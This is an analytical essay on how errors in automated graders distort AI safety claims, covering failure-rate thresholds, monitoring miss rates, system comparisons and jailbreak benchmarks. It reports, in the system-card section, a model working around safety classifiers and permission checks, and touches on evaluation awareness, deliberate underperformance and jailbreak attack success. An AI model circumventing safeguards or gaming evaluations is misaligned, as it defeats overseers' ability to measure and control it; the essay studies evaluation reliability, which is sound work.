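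The paper's theorem adds to the 5% risk a remainder that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, $1/\sqrt{n_1}$ and $1/\sqrt{n_0}$, although the paper describes the 5% as guaranteed for finite samples. With five failing reference cases, $1/\sqrt{5}$ is 0.45. The theorem doesn't give the constant that multiplies this, so the real risk may be far below 45%, but the theorem doesn't establish that it is 5%. Feng, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for rare failures and suggest exact binomial bounds as a future improvement.

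In the main simulation, the stated limit on the failure rate was 25%, people labelled 100 responses and the grader judged 10,000. Over 1,000 trials per setting, the test controlled the rate at which unsafe systems passed. It also passed more of the safe systems as the grader's true positive rate rose or its false positive rate fell. In another simulation, the true positive rate stayed at 95% while the false positive rate rose from 5% to 75%. The test still controlled the rate at which unsafe systems passed, but once the false positive rate reached 50%, it passed no more of the safe systems than a test that used only the 100 human labels.

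Tests using small and medium-sized open models as judges showed the same pattern on two collections of offensive comments and one of chatbot answers. On one of these collections, the researchers counted a failure only when two judges agreed, and they report that this raised the true positive rate and lowered the false positive rate. Requiring agreement can't catch more failures than either judge catches alone, so the higher true positive rate must come from some other difference between the set-ups.

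If the lab knew the error rates exactly, it could make the chance of holding back a safe system as small as it liked by grading more responses. Because the test has to estimate them, that chance stops falling at a level that depends on the number of human labels. Prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human-labelled failure rate and adjusts it using the grader's verdicts, usually did better than the new test in these experiments, but it still did much worse than a test with known error rates.

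Four examples in the paper show how poor the estimates can be with few labels. Each uses the same judge and 25 labelled comments from the same collection, yet the estimated false positive rates are 0%, 8%, 16% and 53%. Feng, Shen and colleagues chose these examples because the two tests disagreed, so the examples probably exaggerate the usual spread. The 53% estimate raised the threshold so much that a system with a true error rate of 41% passed a limit of 30%.

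### A 1% limit

The experiments provide little evidence about strict limits, but the formula shows what testing against one requires. Suppose the limit is 1% and the grader has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02. A system that never fails would have an expected reported failure rate of 2.00%, and a system at the limit would have 2.88%. The lab has to detect this difference of 0.88 percentage points while relying on an estimate of the false positive rate.

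The table assumes 10,000 graded responses and 100 failing reference cases. The threshold is what the lab would get if its estimates were exactly right, and the chances are calculated with the same normal approximation as the test.

| Acceptable reference cases | Threshold for the reported rate | Chance of passing if the system never fails | Chance of passing if it fails 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
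| 500 | 1.82% | 39% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 2.11% | 59% | 24% |
| 2,000 | 2.30% | 81% | 34% |
| 5,000 | 2.45% | 97% | 52% |

With 500 acceptable reference cases, even a perfect system passes only 39% of the time, and grading an unlimited number of responses would raise that only to about 41%. With 5,000 reference cases, a perfect system nearly always passes, but a system that fails at half the permitted rate passes only about half the time.

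The false positive rate doesn't have to be below the limit, but the lab has to know it precisely. For a perfect system to pass 95% of the time, the standard error of the false positive rate can be at most

$$\frac{(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,L}{3.3}$$

even when the lab has plenty of graded responses and knows the true positive rate well. For a good grader this is roughly a quarter of the limit. The number of acceptable reference cases must then be at least

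$$n_0 \approx \frac{10.8\;\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2L^2}$$

The example requires about 2,700 labels. With the same grader and a limit of 0.1%, it would require about 270,000, because a limit ten times lower requires a hundred times as many labels. Reducing the grader's false positive rate to 0.2% would lower that to about 27,000.

The lab may not need the grader at all. If people label 299 random responses and find no failures, the lab can claim with 95% confidence, without the grader, that the failure rate is below 1%. *Noisy but Valid* gives a condition under which the grader improves on the human labels alone, and the example doesn't meet it. For a system that fails 0.5% of the time, the grader's false positive rate would have to be below about 0.2%. At 2%, false alarms outnumber real failures by about four to one, and estimating how many there are adds more uncertainty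 than the extra verdicts remove.

A grader is much more useful if people review every response it fails. In 10,000 responses from a system with a 0.5% failure rate, this grader would fail about 244, made up of 45 real failures and 199 false alarms. If the reviewers remove all the false alarms, the combined procedure has a false positive rate of zero. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.74%, and the system passes almost every time because its expected reported rate is 0.45%. The lab needs about 244 reviews instead of thousands of acceptable reference cases, but the claim now depends on how many failures the grader misses.

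### Missed failures

False alarms raise the reported failure rate and can make a safe system look unsafe. Missed failures have the opposite effect. If a system fails 3% of the time and reviewers remove the false alarms, the expected reported rate is 2.7% with a grader that catches 90% of failures. With a grader that catches only 20%, the expected rate is 0.6%, and the system appears to meet a 1% limit.

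A true positive rate of 20% is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checked AI agents handling customer transactions and estimated that it recognised about 18 to 22% of the types of failure present. Because this is a share of failure types rather than of individual failures, the paper treats its correction of the failure rate as an order-of-magnitude illustration. It concludes more firmly that when such a judge reports no failures, putting an upper limit on the true failure rate requires independent human data.

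Suppose a lab grades 10,000 responses and finds no failures. If the grader is known to catch at least 90% of failures, the true failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. If the grader catches only 20%, the bound rises to 0.15%. If the lab doesn't know what share of failures the grader catches, there is no bound, because a grader that passes everything would give the same result.

The grader's true positive rate is hard to estimate because failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.5%, people have to label 5,000 random responses to find about 25 failures. If the grader catches 23 of those, the 95% interval for its true positive rate still runs from about 74% to 99%. Reviewing only the responses that the grader failed can't show how many failures it missed, because it passed those. If the grader catches half of the failures, people have to read about 400 passed responses to find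 one that it missed.

Small samples are especially dangerous when the grader does well on them. If it catches five failures out of five, its estimated true positive rate is 100%, although the real rate could be as low as 55%. The threshold formula then treats the uncertainty in the true positive rate as zero. If flags are reviewed and there are 10,000 responses, the threshold is 0.84%. If the grader actually catches only 55% of failures, a system that fails 1.4% of the time has an expected reported rate of 0.77%, which is below the threshold, so it usually passes. Using an exact lower confidence bound for the true positive rate is safer than using the estimate.

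Feng, Shen and colleagues also test a shortcut in which the lab assumes a range for the grader's error rates based on earlier experience, for example that the grader catches at least half of all failures. The test then passes more safe systems, especially with fewer than 50 labels, but it may pass too many unsafe ones if the grader is worse than the assumed range. Because the safety claim then depends largely on this assumption, the lab should publish it.

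Labs can get more failing cases by planting violations or by taking responses from an older, less safe system. This gives a more precise estimate of the grader's true positive rate, but only for those kinds of failures. Planted violations may be more obvious than those a well-trained chatbot still commits. After developers remove the failures their graders can recognise, the remaining ones may well be those the graders tend to miss.

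### Reference cases that differ from the test cases

The correction assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the reference cases and the test cases. In the recommender study, the judge's error rates on three different catalogues were 2.3%, 7.5% and 21.8%. The people who provided the reference labels could see the judge's verdict, which may have biased their labels toward it and made these rates look too low.

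A grader's performance can depend on the system being graded as well as the subject. Fiedler measures graders by Youden's J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate), which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts contain no information. Two judge models marked answers by two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to MMLU-Pro exam questions.

| Subject | Judge model | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
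|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences between the two systems could be due to chance in mathematics, but they are too large for that in biology. A lab that measured its grader's errors on Qwen's biology answers and applied them to Gemma's would in effect be using a correction for a different instrument. For Mistral Large grading Gemma's biology answers, the 95% interval for J includes zero, so the grader's verdicts may carry no information. Because the correction divides by J, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate grows to more than ten points when J is 0.09.

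The safety example is less extreme, since J is 0.88, but the limit is so low that a small mismatch can reverse the result. Suppose the grader's false positive rate is 2% on the lab's 5,000 acceptable reference cases but 1% on the new system's responses. A system that truly fails 1.5% of the time has an expected reported failure rate of 2.3%, below the threshold of 2.45%. It passes about two thirds of the time, though the test is supposed to pass it less than 5% of the time. If the false positive rate on the new responses is 3% instead, even a perfect system passes only about 2% of the time.

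Fiedler explains that reusing reference cases is valid if the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is right, not on which system wrote it. Checking this requires labelling some responses from each system, so reuse saves less labelling. For a claim about rare failures, the safest reference cases are a random sample of the responses that the claim covers. The lab also has to choose its grader on separate data, because picking the one that did best on the reference cases would make the estimated error rates too low.

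### What developers and governments report

Developers already publish claims of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with permission checks turned off. According to the card's summary, these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and monitoring found no deliberate underperformance or overtly malicious actions. Anthropic gave a similar figure for Claude Opus 5 in July.

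The summary of the September card gives no true or false positive rate for the monitoring. If nobody reviewed the flagged completions, the low figure does limit the false positive rate, because a false positive rate of even 0.1% would have produced a reported rate about ten times higher. The figure doesn't limit how much the monitoring misses. The true rate could be as high as about 0.011% if the monitoring catches 90% of such behavior, 0.05% if it catches 20%, and 1% if it catches 1%. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a separate section on evaluations of its automated offline monitoring, so readers need that document to interpret the percentages in the system card.

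In an earlier check, Anthropic drew 1,000 random transcripts from its dangerous capability evaluations, according to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, and a researcher followed up those it flagged. This follow-up could correct false alarms but not find cases the grader missed. If such a review confirmed no cases, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be about 0.3% for a grader that catches 90% of cases and 1.5% for one that catches 20%. The grader also came from the same model family as the system it graded, so the two may have shared blind spots.

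Grader error matters less when the reported rate is high. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model scored transcripts of behavioral tests for signs that Claude had recognised a test and acted on it, and 43% of transcripts reached the reporting threshold. cheema objects that confusing wording and incomplete results make the real prevalence unclear. Errors in the judge's verdicts alone would probably not change the figure much. If the judge erred 5% of the time in each direction, a reported 43% would correct to 42%, whereas a reported 6% would correct to 1%.

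Official guidance asks evaluators to check their graders but doesn't specify how accurate the graders must be. In July 2026, NAAIMES, a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It builds on a draft by the US standards agency NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until the end of March. NAAIMES advises evaluators to validate LLM judges against human judgments on a representative sample, consider several judges or rubrics, and keep the judges' logs. It sets no minimum sample size or maximum error rate. Its guidance mainly covers capability tests and excludes safeguard tests and measurements of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, which is where claims about rare failures usually arise.

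A representative sample is also a poor way to find out how many rare failures a grader misses. If a system fails 0.5% of the time, a sample of 200 responses contains one failure on average, so an evaluator could learn almost nothing about the grader's true positive rate. The sample needs extra failing cases, and the evaluator should report results on them separately.

To check a claim that failures are rarer than a stated limit, a reader needs the number of graded responses, the grader's true and false positive rates, and the number of reference cases used to estimate each rate. The reader also needs to know whether people reviewed the flagged responses and whether the reference cases came from the same system as the graded responses. The summary of the September system card provides none of this information for its figure of 0.01%.

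## Claims that compare systems or search for one failure

Many safety claims involve no stated limit, such as a developer's claim that its new chatbot is safer than its old one or a rival's. People often defend using an imperfect grader in such comparisons by arguing that its errors cancel because it grades both systems.

They cancel only in part, and only if the grader has the same error rates on both systems. Applying the formula that links true and reported rates to each system and subtracting gives

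$$p_A - p_B = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

If the grader has the same error rates on both systems, the measured difference between them is smaller on average than the true difference but keeps its sign, so the safer system still scores better on average. With a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02, a true difference of 10 percentage points becomes 8.8, and the lab can recover the true difference by dividing by 0.88. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) adds that no single factor can correct the difference if the error rates differ between the two systems.

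### Equally safe systems with different scores

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. The expected reported failure rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. Those figures imply the following error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
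| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Real failures caught, per 100 responses | 38 | 45 |
| False alarms, per 100 responses | 8 | 15 |
| Reported failure rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge calls responses harmful more readily when they come from system B. Neither accuracy nor Youden's J shows this difference, because accuracy is equal for the two systems and J is 0.60 for both. Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between systems before using one correction for both. This example would pass that check, but Fiedler says passing is necessary, not sufficient.

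Using one system's error rates to correct both can be worse than no correction. In one of Fiedler's simulations, J was 0.3 for one system and 0.6 for the other, and the shared correction gave a more biased estimate of the difference than the raw verdicts did. On the biology questions described earlier, a shared correction produced a confident result in favour of the wrong system.

Real judges treat systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge changes which system looks safer. Other researchers found that measured attack success rates fall as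 responses get longer. Extra text at the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless, so the judge's error rates probably depend on length. If so, a system could look safer just because its responses are longer.

### Differences between versions and conditions

The same problem arises when a lab compares two versions of one system, or one system under two conditions. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, writes the grader's net error on condition $j$ as

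$$b_j = \text{FPR}_j(1-\theta_j) - (1-\text{TPR}_j)\,\theta_j$$

The first term is the share of all responses that are false alarms, and the second is the share that are misses. The error in a reported difference is exactly $b_A - b_B$.

In Crayton's experiment, six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. A follow-up prompt then asked the model to reconsider or pressured it in some way, and an automatic grader combining rules with an LLM judge counted unsupported claims. In a check of 288 responses, the grader had an F1 score of 0.916. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases caught, and 0.916 would normally count as good. But the false positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 error in 38 responses) to 33.3% (7 in 21) across the six types of prompt, and a test across all six could not rule out chance as the reason for the differences.

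A second check, on 300 matched pairs of model and question, gives firmer evidence. According to the automatic grader, telling the model that it surely knew the answer raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points compared with the neutral prompt. According to the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 7.8. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of labels. The reference labels came from another language model rather than people, so the 2.3 could also be wrong, although a third model gave the same figure.

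For one of those other comparisons, Crayton also corrected the automatic result using separate error rates for each prompt. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Using the reference labels for the matched responses directly gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The two methods were not compared on equal terms, because the direct method used 600 labels and the correction only 96. Still, a lab that can afford the labels should use them on matched responses from both conditions, because that measures the difference it plans to report.

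Training a system can change the grader's error rates from one version of the system to the next. Suppose people review every flagged response, so no false alarms remain. The old version fails 4% of the time and the grader catches 90% of those failures, so the reported rate is 3.6%. The developer then trains the system on the failures the grader found. The new version fails 3% of the time, but the grader catches only half of the remaining failures, so the reported rate is 1.5%. The reported rate has fallen by 58%, while the true rate has fallen by 25%.

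### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a system's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. Each system received the requests in plain form and again transformed by known types of attack, such as role-play. The researchers published results for eleven attacks and left out a twelfth because the evaluator could not handle it properly.

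On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The benchmark's term for this 7.57-point difference is the resilience gap. The three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than for plain requests.

The evaluator is a set of language models that check for refusals, decode disguised text and score each response on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. Fixed rules turn the scores into a safe or unsafe verdict. Maple and colleagues compared these verdicts with human labels on 859 responses. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 with good agreement (0.88), and one reviewer labelled each of the rest. The evaluator passed 16.4% of the hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The researchers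 had deliberately kept the first figure low, which tends to raise the second.

If these rates applied to every response, TPR − FPR would be 0.836 − 0.379 = 0.457. The grader would report failure rates of 42.5% and 47.0% for systems that truly fail 10% and 20% of the time, so a 10-point difference would shrink to about 4.6 points. Detecting that difference would take roughly nine times as many responses as with a perfect grader.

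But the rates can't apply to every response. With a false positive rate of 37.9%, even a system that never fails would have a reported failure rate of about 37.9%, and the reported averages were far lower. Correcting the 18.65% with the published error rates gives a failure rate of −42%. If the evaluator flags unsafe responses at least as often as safe ones, its average false positive rate can't have exceeded about 11% on plain requests or 19% under attack. The published error rates come from a different mix of responses than the results do, possibly because the 859 labelled responses included fewer straightforward refusals, which are easy to grade.

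Grader errors can distort the resilience gap, which compares two kinds of response that probably differ in how hard they are to grade. If the false positive rate were 5% on plain requests and 12% under attack, a system that never failed would appear to have a 7-point gap. Errors can also lower the measured gap. Maple and colleagues list three possible explanations for the negative gaps: the system didn't understand the transformed request, the evaluator didn't understand the response, or the system recognised the attack. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

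### Relative grades and withheld results

Maple and colleagues say that the unsafe rates should not be treated as precise, but that the evaluator was stable enough for relative grades. Each grade depends on a system's unsafe rate divided by that of a fixed reference system. They argue that comparing systems under the same evaluator cancels part of the error the systems share. They add that the error may vary between systems, hazards and attacks, so it may not cancel uniformly.

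Dividing removes less shared error than one might expect. If the evaluator only missed failures, and missed the same share for every system, the ratio would be exactly right. False alarms add roughly the same amount to both rates, which pulls the ratio toward 1. Suppose the true positive rate is 83.6% and the false positive rate is 5% for all systems:

| True failure rate | True ratio and grade | Reported rate | Reported ratio and grade |
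|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25, Very Good | 5.4% | 0.82, Good |
| 2% (reference) | 1.00, Good | 6.6% | 1.00, Good |
| 10% | 5.00, Poor | 12.9% | 1.96, Fair |

The systems are ranked in the correct order, but their grades make them look more alike than they are. The top grade, Excellent, requires a reported rate of at most 0.1%, which is almost impossible to achieve when the false positive rate is 5%. If the false positive rate were 8% for the safest system and still 5% for the others, the safest system's reported rate would be 8.4%, and it would rank below the reference system, which actually fails four times as often.

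The benchmark publishes a grade and a resilience gap for each system, but it publishes results for each hazard only as an average over all eight systems. Child-safety experts had advised that separate results for each system on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it. Maple and colleagues adopted a member organisation's proposed condition that such sensitive results be published only with margins of error. They could not meet it because the evaluator gives only a yes/no verdict, so any margin would have covered sampling error but not the evaluator's errors. The samples are also small. With 24 plain requests per hazard, one verdict changes a system's rate by 4.2 percentage points, and the published average of 1.56% for violent crimes represents 3 flagged responses out of 192.

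Withholding these results seems right, though the same objection applies to some extent to the overall grades, which also lack a margin for evaluator error. MLCommons was more cautious with version 0.5, anonymising all results and calling the evaluator's error rates "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". The average gap for text systems has fallen from 19.8 points in that version to 7.57, but this doesn't show that systems became safer, because the systems, requests, attacks and evaluator all changed.

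### One success in many attempts

Some claims depend on a single failure. Researchers who test safeguards often make many attempts at each harmful request and count the request as a success if the grader flags any of the responses. If the false positive rate is $f$ and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^K$$

If a system always handles a request safely, a grader with a 1% false positive rate still has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success in 100 attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use the same calculation to show that the chance is 39.5% for 50 attempts. They conclude that researchers should validate a grader on the whole procedure, including the step that picks one response from many, and not only on single responses.

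The 63% is an upper bound if 1% is the average false positive rate over all requests and the rate varies between requests. Suppose a tenth of the requests have a false positive rate of 10% and the rest have none. The average is still 1%, but only about 10% of requests would produce a false success. An attack that searches for responses the grader will flag raises the chance of a false success, because the false positive rate on those responses can be much higher than on ordinary ones.

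Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small, older model, without any attack. With one response per request, none of their three graders found a success. With 100 responses per request, a search for refusal phrases counted 100% of the requests as successes, a trained classifier 80%, and a language model with a detailed rubric 50%. An informal review by one of the researchers found about 42%. Repeated attempts therefore seem to have uncovered many real successes, along with false ones whose number depended heavily on the grader.

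Two attacks' success rates are comparable only if both attacks had the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the second had one. They also sent each request in another set unchanged 50 times at a high temperature, which succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best attack in an earlier study of those requests had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

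### Requiring several positive verdicts

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how often responses flagged by an automatic judge are harmful. Four open models answered 100 harmful requests, sent either directly or through one of four attacks. People labelled 6,642 of the responses the judge had flagged. Only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, even though the labels counted any real attempt to comply as harmful, including one with wrong information.

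Four other safety judges then graded a balanced set of these responses and did little better than chance. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge's score for ranking harmful responses above harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance. The "coin flip" result applies only to responses that a judge had already flagged. This screening removed most of the clear refusals, which any of these judges would probably have graded correctly, so they would probably do better on the full set of responses. But a second judge may add little when the first has raised a false alarm. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

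False alarms also changed which attack looked best. In one comparison, a method that samples many responses had the highest reported success rate. After the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were truly harmful, that method had the lowest rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged response independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71% with five and 92% with ten. But anyone who keeps trying will eventually collect ten false alarms, so the lab also has to set the number of attempts in advance. The next table assumes 100 attempts, a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

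| Flags needed to count a success | System never fails | System fails 1% of the time | System fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 85% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 26% | 57% | 98% |
| 3 | 8% | 29% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 4% | 64% |

Requiring five flags almost eliminates false successes, but it also misses most systems that fail once in a hundred attempts. For a severe hazard, a failure that rare may be what the lab is looking for. The rule also fails if the system has a harmless behavior that the grader always flags, because all five flags could then come from that behavior.

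Having a person check the flagged responses is usually better. In a test with 50 requests and 100 attempts each, a false positive rate of 1% produces about 50 false alarms, which someone can read in a day. One confirmed failure then proves that the system can fail, whatever the grader's error rates. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, shows why this check is worthwhile. It checked equal numbers of judged attack successes and failures for each of two judges. Agreement was 94% and 98%, and every error was a false success, so about 12% and 4% of the checked successes were wrong.

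Checking flagged responses doesn't help with the opposite claim, that a search found no failures. If a system fails on 1% of attempts, a perfect grader has a 63% chance of catching at least one failure in 100 attempts. A grader that catches a random 20% of failures has an 18% chance. If the grader always passes that kind of failure, no number of attempts will reveal it.

### Which error limits which claim

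A judge that scores on a scale can be biased toward one system, which is the equivalent of unequal error rates in pass/fail verdicts. This bias limits how small the minimum detectable difference can be. The table covers both scores and pass/fail verdicts.

| Claim | Grader error that limits it most | What reduces that error |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are rarer than a stated limit | The false positive rate and the uncertainty about it; after people review the flags, the share of failures missed | Review of every flagged response, and enough known failures to measure the misses |
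| One system is safer than another | Differences in error rates between the systems, or a judge's bias toward one of them | Reference labels from each system, and judge models from several developers |
| A new version is safer than the old one | Changes in error rates between versions, and any change in the grader itself | An unchanged grader, and reference labels on matched responses from both versions |
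| A system failed at least once in many attempts | The false positive rate, which compounds with each attempt | A person's check of the flagged responses |
| A search found no failures | Failures that the grader consistently misses | Tests with known failures of the same kind |
| A single response is acceptable | Repeat noise, disagreement between judge models or wordings about that case, and errors they share | Several judge models and wordings, a guard band, and human review of close cases |
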